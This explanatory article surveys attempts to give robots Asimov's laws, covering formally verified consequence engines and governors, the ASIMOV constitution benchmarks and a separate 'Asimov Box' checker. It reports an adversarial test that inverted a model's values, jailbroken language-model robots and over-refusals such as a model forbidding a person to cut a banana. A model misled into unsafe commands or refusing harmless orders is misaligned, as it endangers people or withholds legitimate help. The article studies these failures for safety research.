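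The robot could also warn people before it blocks them. A warning helps a person who hasn't noticed the danger and barely inconveniences one who has. Ghose and colleagues mention research on robots that steer people towards safer goals, but object that this approach assumes people are uncertain and open to influence. Someone who knows what they want may hear the warning and keep walking. Most people would probably want the robot to let a competent adult go at that point, but the inaction clause would still require it to stand in the way.

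## Checking the robot's choices by formal verification

Engineers cannot prove that a robot's predictions about people will come true, but it is easier to prove what the robot will choose once it has made them. One way is model checking, in which a program called a model checker explores every possible run of another program and tests whether each run satisfies a stated property. If a run doesn't, the checker reports it as a counterexample.

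Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, worked with Alan Winfield to apply this method to the 2014 consequence engine. Their model checker handled only programs that run in Java, and the e-puck's controller was written in Python, so Dennis and colleagues wrote a new version of the engine. The prototype took less than a week to write. Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), a page from the project's online notebook, reproduces the code changes and daily summaries.

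### A filter that puts humans first

The new engine is declarative, which means that the programmer states the priorities and the severity of each outcome, and general rules do the rest. Once it has simulated every available action, the engine filters them:

1. Begin with all the available actions.
2. For each action, add up the severity of everything predicted to happen to humans, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
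3. Do the same for robots, using only the actions that survived step 2.

Let *A* be the actions still available and *S*ₖ(*a*) the total severity of action *a* for actors of type *k*. The filter keeps *a* if *S*ₖ(*a*) ≤ *S*ₖ(*b*) for every *b* in *A*. After filtering, the robot's ordinary software picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

This made-up example uses the severities from 2014, which were 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

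| Action | Total for humans | Total for robot | Distance to goal afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | 10 | 0 | 1 | Out at step 2 |
| Block the human, then fall in | 4 | 10 | 2 | Out at step 3 |
| Block the human from the near side | 4 | 4 | 3 | Chosen |
| Block the human from the far side | 4 | 4 | 5 | Further from the goal |

The if-then rule of 2014 would have output all three blocking actions, because it ignored the robot's safety once a human was in danger. The filter is closer to the strict priority in Asimov's text, although the engine still has no Second Law. The filter has no weights for a designer to get wrong, and progress towards the goal cannot restore an action that step 2 has removed. If the human would fall whatever the robot did, all four actions would pass step 2, and step 3 would choose the one that keeps the robot safe.

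Dennis and colleagues add up the severities for all humans because they want the robot to harm as few people as possible. This gives humans strict priority over robots, but it doesn't give falls strict priority over collisions. With the severities above, pushing past three bystanders to reach a fourth person would score at least 12, and leaving the fourth person to fall would score 10, so the robot would let the person fall. A designer who disliked that could compare the number of falls first and count collisions only to break ties.

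### Two humans on a grid

The checker needed a finite number of positions, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the physical arena with a 5 by 5 grid and put the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side. In each time step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine predicted a fall when a human stood on a square next to the hole.

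The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because in some runs they do. Dennis and colleagues then tried a narrower property, which required two extra markers in the simulation. One showed that a human was in danger, and the other showed that the robot had a safe path to that human. The markers had no effect on the robot and existed only so that the property could refer to them. With □ now meaning "at every moment from here on", the property for each human *h* is

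□((danger(*h*) ∧ path(*h*)) → □¬fallen(*h*))

The checker proved for both H1 and H2 that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human never falls.

The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never falls, and H2 falls with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32). This probability is exact because PRISM calculates it from the model instead of estimating it from a sample of runs.

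The difference between the two humans comes from the robot's first move. At the start, nobody is next to the hole, so the engine detects no danger and the robot heads for its goal. It can't get there in one move, so it goes to the closest square to the goal that it can safely reach, which is the far corner. The humans may then move next to the hole. From the corner, the robot has a clear path to H1, but the hole lies between it and H2. The robot would fall in before it reached H2, so it can't stop H2 from falling in on the next step.

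The 2014 e-puck failed because it kept changing its target. The grid robot doesn't do this, but its reasonable first move happens to put H2 out of reach. Every later choice is the best one still available.

The grid could not have reproduced the dithering anyway, because a robot that crosses the whole arena in one time step is never partway through a rescue that it could abandon. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference in the probabilities mainly to this simplification. They add that the humans also behaved differently, since the H-robots of 2014 drove steadily towards the hole. Checking every possible run of the model therefore did not reveal the dithering, which had been obvious in 33 runs with physical robots.

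The proof about safe paths also depends partly on the layout. If both humans had been in danger and the robot had had a safe path to each, it might have been able to save only one, and the property would have been false for the other. This never happened, because whenever both humans stepped towards the hole together, the hole blocked the robot's way to H2. The property was true of H2 in those runs only because there was no safe path. Dennis and colleagues point out that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

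### Checking the engine without a world

Dennis and colleagues next removed the grid and checked the engine by itself, so that the results would not depend on one layout. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for one action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. The checker went through all of them, including some that no real arena would produce.

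The check proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will let the human fall only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action that destroys the robot only if every alternative would put the robot or the human in the hole, or involve the human in a collision. The engine therefore has the priorities its designers intended, at least when there is one human. The check didn't cover larger groups, so it could not have found the problem with the three bystanders.

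These results cover how the engine acts on predictions, so they would hold even if every prediction were wrong. If the simulator misses a hole, for example, all four actions look safe. The engine then picks the one nearest the goal, as the checker proved it would, and a person falls. On the grid, H2 can likewise fall even though every choice the engine made followed its rules.

Bremner and colleagues accept this limit as unavoidable in an unpredictable world. They say nobody can show that such a robot always does the right thing, but it is possible to show that it acts for the right reasons. In their 2018 paper on practical challenges, Dennis and Fisher propose building robots around the same division. Several specialised programs would gather evidence, for example about safety or privacy, and a separate "ethical arbiter" would choose among the options. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's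 logic separately from the accuracy of the evidence. This division is sensible, but checking the evidence is the harder half of the job. Short of exhaustive proof, whoever does it would have to rely on the kinds of tests that gave such mixed results for predicting pedestrians.

Another limit that Dennis and colleagues list is that the engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can't detect when an action leads to a position where every further choice is bad. This happened to H2. A robot that planned two moves ahead might have chosen a first square with a clear line to both humans.

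The engine also ignores context, so it treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. Dennis and colleagues expect this to be too simple for a home robot, which may have to weigh a person's privacy against a duty to report something. A designer also can't make an exception for a severe loss to the robot. Dennis and colleagues suggest it might be acceptable for a robot to move "too close" to a human to avoid its own destruction, but a filter that considers humans first would rule this out. Finally, somebody outside the program has to set the priorities, and the engine can't work out from first principles whether they are good.

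### A governor written for the checker

The 2015 proofs were about a new program, not the one the e-pucks had run. Bremner and colleagues, who included all three researchers from the earlier work, concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model of an ethical component when it is mixed in with the rest of a robot's code. So for their 2019 NAO robot, they wrote the component from the start in a form that a checker could use.

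Bremner and colleagues built a library called BDIPython so that the robot's choices could be formally verified. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, a style of programming in which the program keeps an explicit list of what it takes to be true and acts by rules that refer to the list. One belief might be that danger is close, and another that walking to table B is an available task. A translator automatically converts the rules into the form that the model checker needs. The checker still examines a model of the program rather than the Python code itself, so the researchers recommend developing a tool that works directly on the code for full assurance.

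The supervising component, often called a governor, compares tasks on one measure for each law, in the order of the laws. A difference counts only if at least one of the tasks fails a fixed standard, such as keeping the human 1.5 metres from the hazard. If none of the tasks from the robot's ordinary software keeps the human far enough away, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. The governor also logs its beliefs and comparisons so that an investigator can later reconstruct why it chose a task.

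Bremner and colleagues translated each law into a property of the chosen task:

- **First Law:** the task does not put the human in significant danger, or the alternative would put them in more.
- **Second Law:** if the alternative would bring the robot closer to where it was ordered to go, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- **Third Law:** if the alternative would be safer for the robot, it would either leave the robot much further from its ordered destination or put the human much closer to danger.

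The checker tried every possible set of comparisons between tasks and found no case that broke any of the properties, but the computation required grew very quickly with the number of tasks.

| Tasks compared | Rankings considered | Time for each property | States in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 43 to 52 seconds | 1,192 |
| 3 | All | Stopped after a week | Not completed |
| 3 | Consistent ones only | 64 to 76 hours | 1,708,076 |

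The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of tasks. On each of the three measures, one task may be better than, worse than or tied with another, so a pair of tasks has 27 possibilities. Three tasks form three pairs, which raises the number to roughly 27³, or 19,683. Five tasks form ten pairs, and 27¹⁰ is about 200 trillion. The tie-breaking rules add still more.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough because the planner generates three. In the rescue trials, however, the governor compared five tasks, made up of those three points and the two tables. The result probably extends to five tasks, because the governor picks a task only if it beats each of the others in a separate comparison, but the checker did not confirm the five-task case.

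The three properties only restrict which task the governor may choose, so a governor that never chose anything would satisfy all of them. Bremner and colleagues therefore tested a fourth property, that the governor eventually chooses some task. The checker quickly found a counterexample in which circular rankings left the governor with no best task. For a robot with a duty to rescue, failing to choose a task would be a serious failure.

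Real distances can't be circular in this way, so the team told the checker to consider only consistent rankings. The checker then proved the fourth property in about three days, and the smaller search also let it finish the other three. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the governor's comparisons are consistent, on the assumption that no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. The proofs therefore don't cover two rescues that are exactly equal on every measure. In that case neither would beat the other and the governor would choose neither, though measurement noise makes such a tie unlikely on a physical robot. The team also describes a way to monitor such assumptions while a robot is running, so that it can react if one turns out to be false.

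Bremner and colleagues ran the governor on a NAO in repeats of the 2017 experiments, and the robot followed the laws in every trial they report. In the first rescue, it misjudged how long the walk would take and approached the H-robot from the side, but still came close enough for the H-robot to stop. With an extra rule switched on that favours arriving early, the robot was standing in the H-robot's path in time. The proofs apply to both rescues because they don't cover walking times. Bremner and colleagues believe theirs was the first formally verified ethical robot, though they verified only the part that chooses between tasks, and they add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario.

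### When the specification is wrong

A model checker tests whether a program satisfies a formula, not whether the formula expresses what its author meant. For example, the First Law property printed in the accepted manuscript of the 2019 paper has its two tasks in the wrong order, so it would forbid the robot from choosing a task because that task is better for the human. This must be a misprint, because the governor makes that kind of choice, so the checker would have rejected the property. A mistake that made a property too weak would be harder to notice, since the checker would report success.

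In 2024, Dennis and Fisher described a more serious case from their own work, a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire. Its software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits an action with both good and bad results only if, among other conditions, the good outweighs the bad and the bad is not the means to the good.

The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources. It was dark, so people could leave only if the house turned on the lights. Evacuating them with the lights on had a total value of 9, which met the first of these conditions. But the second condition made the evacuation impermissible, because having the lights on had a negative value and was the means by which people got out.

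The program had applied the principle correctly, but the designers had not foreseen what the principle implied once they gave the lights a negative value. Dennis and Fisher doubt that the future occupants would have noticed either if asked to approve the rules. The designers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a by-product of having the lights on. The lights would then no longer be bad in themselves, and the house could use them to get people out.

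Dennis and Fisher conclude that designers need two kinds of checks. The first establishes that the program follows its rules, as the checks on the consequence engine and the governor did. The second tests whether the rules produce the behavior people want in situations where they already know what that is, such as "the house evacuates in every fire, by day or night". Dennis and Fisher had earlier run the second kind of check on software for an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. The checker went through different combinations of landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

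With the second kind of check, a designer could require that a care robot let a competent adult go for a steep walk. A robot that faithfully followed Asimov's First Law would fail whenever it predicted a fall, and a pass would mean that the programmer had departed from the law. However, the method depends on somebody thinking of the right situations, and it can't settle disagreements about what the robot should do.

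### Checking an agent again after it learns

All of these proofs apply to a program that doesn't change. Dennis and Fisher imagine systems that learn their users' values over time and would have to recheck their ethics as they learned. Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had already worked on the technical side of this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). She was responding to Weld and Etzioni's call for computationally practical ways to make agents obey the First Law, and agreed that the law is too general to implement directly. Her example of a property that a program could check was "Never delete a user's file."

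Each of her agents has a plan in the form of a finite-state machine, which lists the states the agent can be in and the conditions for moving between them. A model checker verifies the plan before the agent starts work. The agent then learns by making small changes to the plan, and rechecks the plan after each one. If the new plan breaks a property, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or another repair.

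Verification is slow, particularly when several agents work together, because the number of joint states multiplies with each agent. Gordon gives the example of two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover is either collecting or delivering, the other also has two states, and the lander has three, so together they have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049. An agent that learns in the middle of an urgent task can't wait for a full check of every joint state.

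Gordon's first solution is to prove in advance that certain kinds of learning never break certain kinds of properties, so the agent doesn't have to check again. For other kinds of learning, she developed methods that check only the part of the plan that a change affects. In her experiments, one of these methods was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking everything. Even a much smaller speedup could determine whether an agent can check itself while it works. The 2019 governor needed about three days to check a single property for three tasks, so it could not have done this.

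Makarova and Abbas's learning algorithm takes a similar approach when it rejects any change of policy that would make compliance too unlikely.

After an agent learns, it may have to recheck one half of the First Law but not the other. The following example isn't Gordon's, but it uses the same kind of plan. Suppose an agent learns to drop one of the moves that its plan allows. The new plan allows nothing that the old one didn't, so if the old plan never led to an injury, the new one won't either, and the agent doesn't have to recheck the prohibition on injuring people. But the dropped move may have been the only one that took the agent to a person in danger, so the agent has to recheck the inaction clause.

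## Giving the laws to robots as written text

For every system described so far, somebody had to translate Asimov's English into a formula, a list of protected conditions or a score. In 2009, roboticists gave the laws' English wording as a reason for not building them into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes this remark and points out that a language model can now take the English without translation.

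### Where the rules go in and what can stop the robot

A robot of this kind often uses two models. A vision-language model chooses the next step, and a vision-language-action model turns that step into movement. Developers usually give the laws to the first model. They write a set of natural-language rules, called a robot constitution, and place it before each request.

The model can then judge an order from a user, the scene in front of the camera, or an action that another model has proposed. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind mostly had it judge instructions. In one example, the context describes a robot chef with a customer waiting, and the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this violated the constitution, cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

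An answer like this is only text, so stopping an arm requires software between the planning model and the motors that blocks any command the judge rejects. Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically separate "safety brain" for this job but did not build it. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a newer DeepMind system that comes closer. Its reasoning model uses the movement models as tools, so it can decline to call one or halt the robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats such judgments as one layer among several, alongside physical and operational safeguards, and notes that no single layer is a perfect barrier.

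Programmers who give a robot written rules don't have to define harm, the task that gave earlier programmers the most trouble. Bringsjord and colleagues left the predicate "Injurious" undefined, and Vanderelst and Winfield measured harm by the distance to a table. A language model has learned from its training data that a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove and that peanuts can hurt somebody with a nut allergy. No designer could list all such cases. But the designer can only find out what the model classifies as harmful by testing it.

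### A benchmark named after Asimov

For the questions with pictures in their test, ASIMOV, Sermanet and colleagues took frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. The right answer can depend on the context. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing the dinner table.

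Other questions came from American hospital reports of injuries, which a model rewrote as scenes just before the accident. A third group consists of dilemmas, some from science fiction and some that a model invented to break a given rule. The collection has about 514,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions, nearly all of them for training. The validation set contains 310 situations and 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of the instructions.

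Human voters judged whether each instruction was undesirable, and the answer they preferred counts as correct. A model's "alignment" is the percentage of cases in which it gave that answer. Guessing gives about 50%. Approving a harmful instruction and rejecting a harmless one both count as errors.

This makes the benchmark an imperfect test of Asimov's laws. If somebody tells a robot to put a bottle in the wrong recycling bin, voters may call the instruction undesirable even though it injures nobody. A model that applied the Three Laws exactly would accept the instruction and lose a mark.

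A question involves the inaction clause only when its writer has included an omission. For example, one instruction tells a school custodian to leave a freshly mopped hallway without putting up warning signs, and the model has to recognise that this is a bad idea. A robot bound by the inaction clause would have to notice the wet floor by itself while busy with something else, and then act.

### How the laws scored

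Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The constitutions included Asimov's Three Laws and a four-law version that adds his later law against harming humanity as a whole. Models wrote many of the others by turning risky images into individual rules and then merging them.

The researchers tested each constitution in two conditions. In the "adversary" condition, the prompt reversed the model's sense of good and bad but told it to keep strictly to its constitution. They did this to see how much of the good behaviour came from the written rules.

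| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Four Laws | 85.0% | 57.3% | 71.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

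In normal use, the Three Laws improved on no rules at all by 1.5 percentage points, which would be about 17 answers on 1,140 labelled instructions. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, slightly better than Asimov's full text. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that such results may reflect the model more than the constitution. This seems right, because the model could already tell most harmful instructions from harmless ones without the laws.

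The paper's headline figure, the 84.3% in the last row, is an average over both conditions. Most of its lead over the 58.6% for no rules comes from the adversary condition; under normal conditions the lead is 4.1 points. The adversary comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had to say whether an instruction violated the text when it had a constitution, but whether the instruction was undesirable when it had none, and the prompt had reversed that second judgment. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the difference.

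The adversary condition still shows how much Asimov's laws depend on the moral judgment of the model reading them. Their score fell 20 points when the model's sense of good and bad was reversed, since a rule against harm gives little guidance to a model that treats harm as good. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" needs no moral judgment, so the reversal should hardly affect it. But detail alone was not enough, as the unamended sets of 32 and 128 generated rules both scored below the Three Laws on average.

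The best constitution has almost 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. People would find it hard to review, and a model takes longer to answer with that much text in its prompt. A set of 32 rules derived from science fiction averaged 82.3% with about 12,500 characters, which looks like a better trade-off.

On the questions based on hospital reports, adding the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. Both models scored highest with six generated rules, with 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Only 163 instructions in this part have human labels, so small differences in score mean little.

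### Amending the First Law

Some of the constitutions in the table were amended automatically. A language model generates a case in which a rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover that case. It repeats this until it finds no more cases or reaches a set number of rounds.

The model's example for the First Law was a robot surgeon. Surgery injures the patient, so a robot that followed the law strictly would refuse to perform a life-saving operation. The amendment lets the robot act if doing so minimises harm. It resolves the conflict between the law's two halves much as the Bristol team did in 2014, by putting harm from action and harm from inaction on one scale. The amended law is more sensible, but it no longer absolutely bans injuring people.

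Amendment improved several constitutions, but the average score of Asimov's Three Laws fell from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and to 67.7% after ten. Sermanet and colleagues observe that rules become more general and wordier as amendment continues. A phrase like "minimise harm" leaves even more to the model's judgment than "may not injure", which may explain the drop in the adversary condition.

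### Tests without a robot

Sermanet and colleagues write that a robot can effectively reject unconstitutional actions, but they did not test this on a physical robot. Their live demonstration was a video call in which the model judged spoken instructions using a participant's camera feed. It allowed the person to cut a banana and objected when a hand lay on the chopping board instead. In other attempts, it refused to let the person cut a banana because bananas are fragile, or an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. Refusing to allow the banana to be cut was a plain mistake, and a robot that made it would break the Second Law by refusing a harmless order.

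People have made robots run by language models break their safety rules, so the team also tested a second model as a check on the first. They gave it seven dangerous driving commands from earlier research, along with camera images. The second model caught five of the seven with the Four Laws and all seven with an amended version. It also caught all seven with no constitution when the prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. Because every command was dangerous, a checker that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

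### Later versions of the benchmark

Jindal and colleagues rebuilt the test later in 2025 as ASIMOV-2.0. The models were worse at predicting the effects of an action than at recognising a danger from a written description. Given a risky situation and a proposed response, the best models correctly predicted whether the response would remove, reduce, increase or not change the risk in 74% of cases, and how severe the likely injury would then be in 66%. The Bristol consequence engine was built to make this kind of forecast, which a rescuer needs more than the ability to recognise the danger.

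A new part of the benchmark tests whether models follow written rules about a robot's physical limits. For example, the rules might limit each arm to 10 kg, require both arms for anything heavier, and forbid lifting more than 20 kg. The model then looks at a picture and points to the objects the robot can safely pick up. The models broke the rules in between 38.6% and 75% of cases, even though this task sounds much easier than ethics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all failed an example in which the robot had to avoid gripping an unevenly weighted object at a point where it would swing out of the clamp.

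Jindal and colleagues lowered the violation rate by training a model on only 200 examples, each of which listed every object in the picture and marked whether it satisfied the rule. The trained model broke the rules less often than any major model. So some failures come from models not applying a rule methodically, and developers can reduce these failures without changing the rule.

DeepMind's newest results, from July 2026, are its own evaluations of its own product. IT Brief UK reports that the company considers Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. Hansen and Xu say it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also halted a humanoid robot when somebody came close and resumed work only once the area was clear.

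*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which replaces questions about scenes with decisions about running a robot. A model must refuse unsafe calls to the movement software, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. This is closer to what a robot under the laws would have to do, although stopping and asking for help are not the same as rescuing someone.

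According to Failure First's *Daily Paper*, another group, Ying, Wang and colleagues, built a benchmark of 9,900 instructions for robots in a simulated environment, inspired by the Three Laws. They tested nine vision-language models and found that they systematically failed to act safely even when they recognised a hazard. A high score on questions about danger may therefore be a poor guide to what a robot will do.

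### Princeton's Asimov Box

In *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots*, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) of Princeton University present a prototype of a separate checker meant to keep people from turning civilian robots to harmful uses. They claim that there have been few if any efforts to implement Asimov's laws, which overlooks three decades of work. Unlike earlier designs, theirs does not give the checker the user's request.

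In an ordinary robot of this kind, the language model sends its commands straight to the motors. The Asimov Box sits between the two. The robot's model plans commands intended to help the user and passes them to the box over a one-way link. The box checks only whether the commands follow the rules, then sends them on to the motors, possibly amended. Glaser and colleagues took the layout from instruments for nuclear inspections, which also have two sides, with parts from the host and from the inspectors.

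Their example is an order to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The software, called KnowDanger, handles it in these steps:

1. The robot's language model turns the order into a plan.
2. The checker examines the plan. If the plan is safe and the checker is certain of this, the robot carries it out.
3. If the checker is uncertain, it selects a physical test. The robot performs the test, and the checker examines the plan again with the new information.
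4. If the plan is unsafe, or the checker can't verify it, the checker drops it without telling the user.

KnowDanger measures certainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers with a chosen probability, such as 90%, of including the right one. If the set contains too many answers, the robot asks for help. The software can also use a knowledge base to discard unreasonable interpretations.

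Glaser and colleagues' system runs another test only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. They estimate the benefit by multiplying the probability that the result would change the decision by the impact of that change. This comparison gives the system a stopping rule, which Weld and Etzioni's vigilant agent lacked. It also departs from Asimov's strict priority, under which cost could never justify skipping a test that might prevent harm.

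For the demonstration, the team used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with an aluminium cube, a uranium cube, a scale and a Geiger counter. The cubes are well chosen because they may look alike to a camera, but uranium is radioactive and weighs about seven times as much as the same volume of aluminium. The robot can therefore use the scale and Geiger counter to learn something it could not work out from the picture. Glaser and colleagues give no success rate, and choosing between two cubes is far simpler than dealing with the range of objects a robot might meet.

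Keeping the user's words from the checker prevents the user from manipulating it through them, but it also removes context. Sermanet and colleagues showed with the chainsaw that the same action can be right or wrong depending on the job, and a checker that receives only the commands would need information about the job from another source. The statistical guarantee is also weaker against a hostile user, because conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble those used to calibrate it, and such a user may deliberately present an unusual one.

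The box enforces only the prohibition on causing harm. It checks plans that the robot's language model has already made, and the only new actions it orders are tests of those plans. If a person were drowning and the model had made no plan to help, the box would have nothing to check. If the model did plan a rescue but the box could not verify that it was safe, the box would drop the plan and the robot would stay where it was. Nobody would be told that they had to step in, which could make the outcome worse.

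### Written rules compared with formal ones

The two approaches put the difficult work in different places.

| | Formula or score | Sentence for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "harm" | The designer defines it | The model supplies it from training |
| Ranking of the laws | The program compares them in a fixed order or weighs them | The text states it, and the model may misapply it |
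| Unforeseen situations | The program ignores what the designer left out | The model can often judge them |
| Changing a rule | Somebody rewrites the program or the formula | Somebody edits a sentence |
| Evidence | Proofs about choices, plus trials | Test scores, plus trials |

Written laws most clearly help robots recognise ordinary dangers. A model that can infer why a child shouldn't have a hot cup of coffee can protect people from harms that no dont-disturb constraint covers. It can also interpret rules about privacy or consent, which a simulator that only predicts collisions cannot represent. Written rules are also easier to edit, and people without programming skills can help edit them. For example, one generated rule forbade a robot to touch door handles without adult supervision. A household would probably delete this rule at once, while a hospital might want to keep it.

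Giving the laws as text doesn't make conflicting duties easier to resolve. A language model asked which of two people to save will usually give an answer, and may give a persuasive reason for it. But the First Law contains no basis for choosing between them, so the reason comes from whatever the model learned in training. If the robot consults the model again a moment later, it may get the other answer and start to dither, as the Bristol robot did.

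The benchmarks can't measure this well, because a question has a correct answer only if enough people agree on one. Jindal and colleagues removed injury scenarios on which their raters disagreed too much. The published dilemmas tend to be easier. In one, an AI ordered to make as many paper clips as possible can either take over the world economy or use a reasonable amount of material. This sets obedience against harm, but almost nobody would find the choice difficult.

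Timing is also unsolved. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can identify when an event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot that reacted that late might not stop somebody from falling into a hole. Smaller models can run faster and on board the robot, but Jindal and colleagues found that they generally scored lower. For example, GPT-5's mini version was 20% less accurate than the full model at identifying the likely injury.

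A late or wrong decision to stop can hurt someone. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that an immediate stop may be dangerous if a robot is carrying a heavy load or keeping its balance, and that a robot should not abandon a protective action when the original risk has grown. For example, a robot holding somebody back from a hole shouldn't let go because its checker's result has become uncertain. The rule "stop when a person is near" would also have prevented every rescue in the Bristol experiments, because each required the robot to approach.

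The greatest loss from giving a robot its laws as text is the ability to guarantee how it will apply them. An engineer can calculate from Vanderelst and Winfield's formula when an order will outweigh a person's safety, and can use model checking to prove that Bremner and colleagues' governor follows its ranking. Nobody can do either for a language model given the sentence "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". Test scores are a poor substitute over a long task, because even a low error rate adds up. Parada describes tasks that involve hundreds of decisions. If a checker had an independent 1% chance of error on each decision, its chance of getting through 200 decisions without an error would be about 13%.

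Engineers could combine the two kinds of rule. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists ASIMOV alongside SAFE-SMART, an evaluation based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A language model could identify that a pan is hot and a child is reaching for it, and a small verified program could then rank the robot's available actions. Dennis and Fisher's ethical arbiter already allows for this kind of evidence. The child's safety would still depend on the model detecting the hazard.
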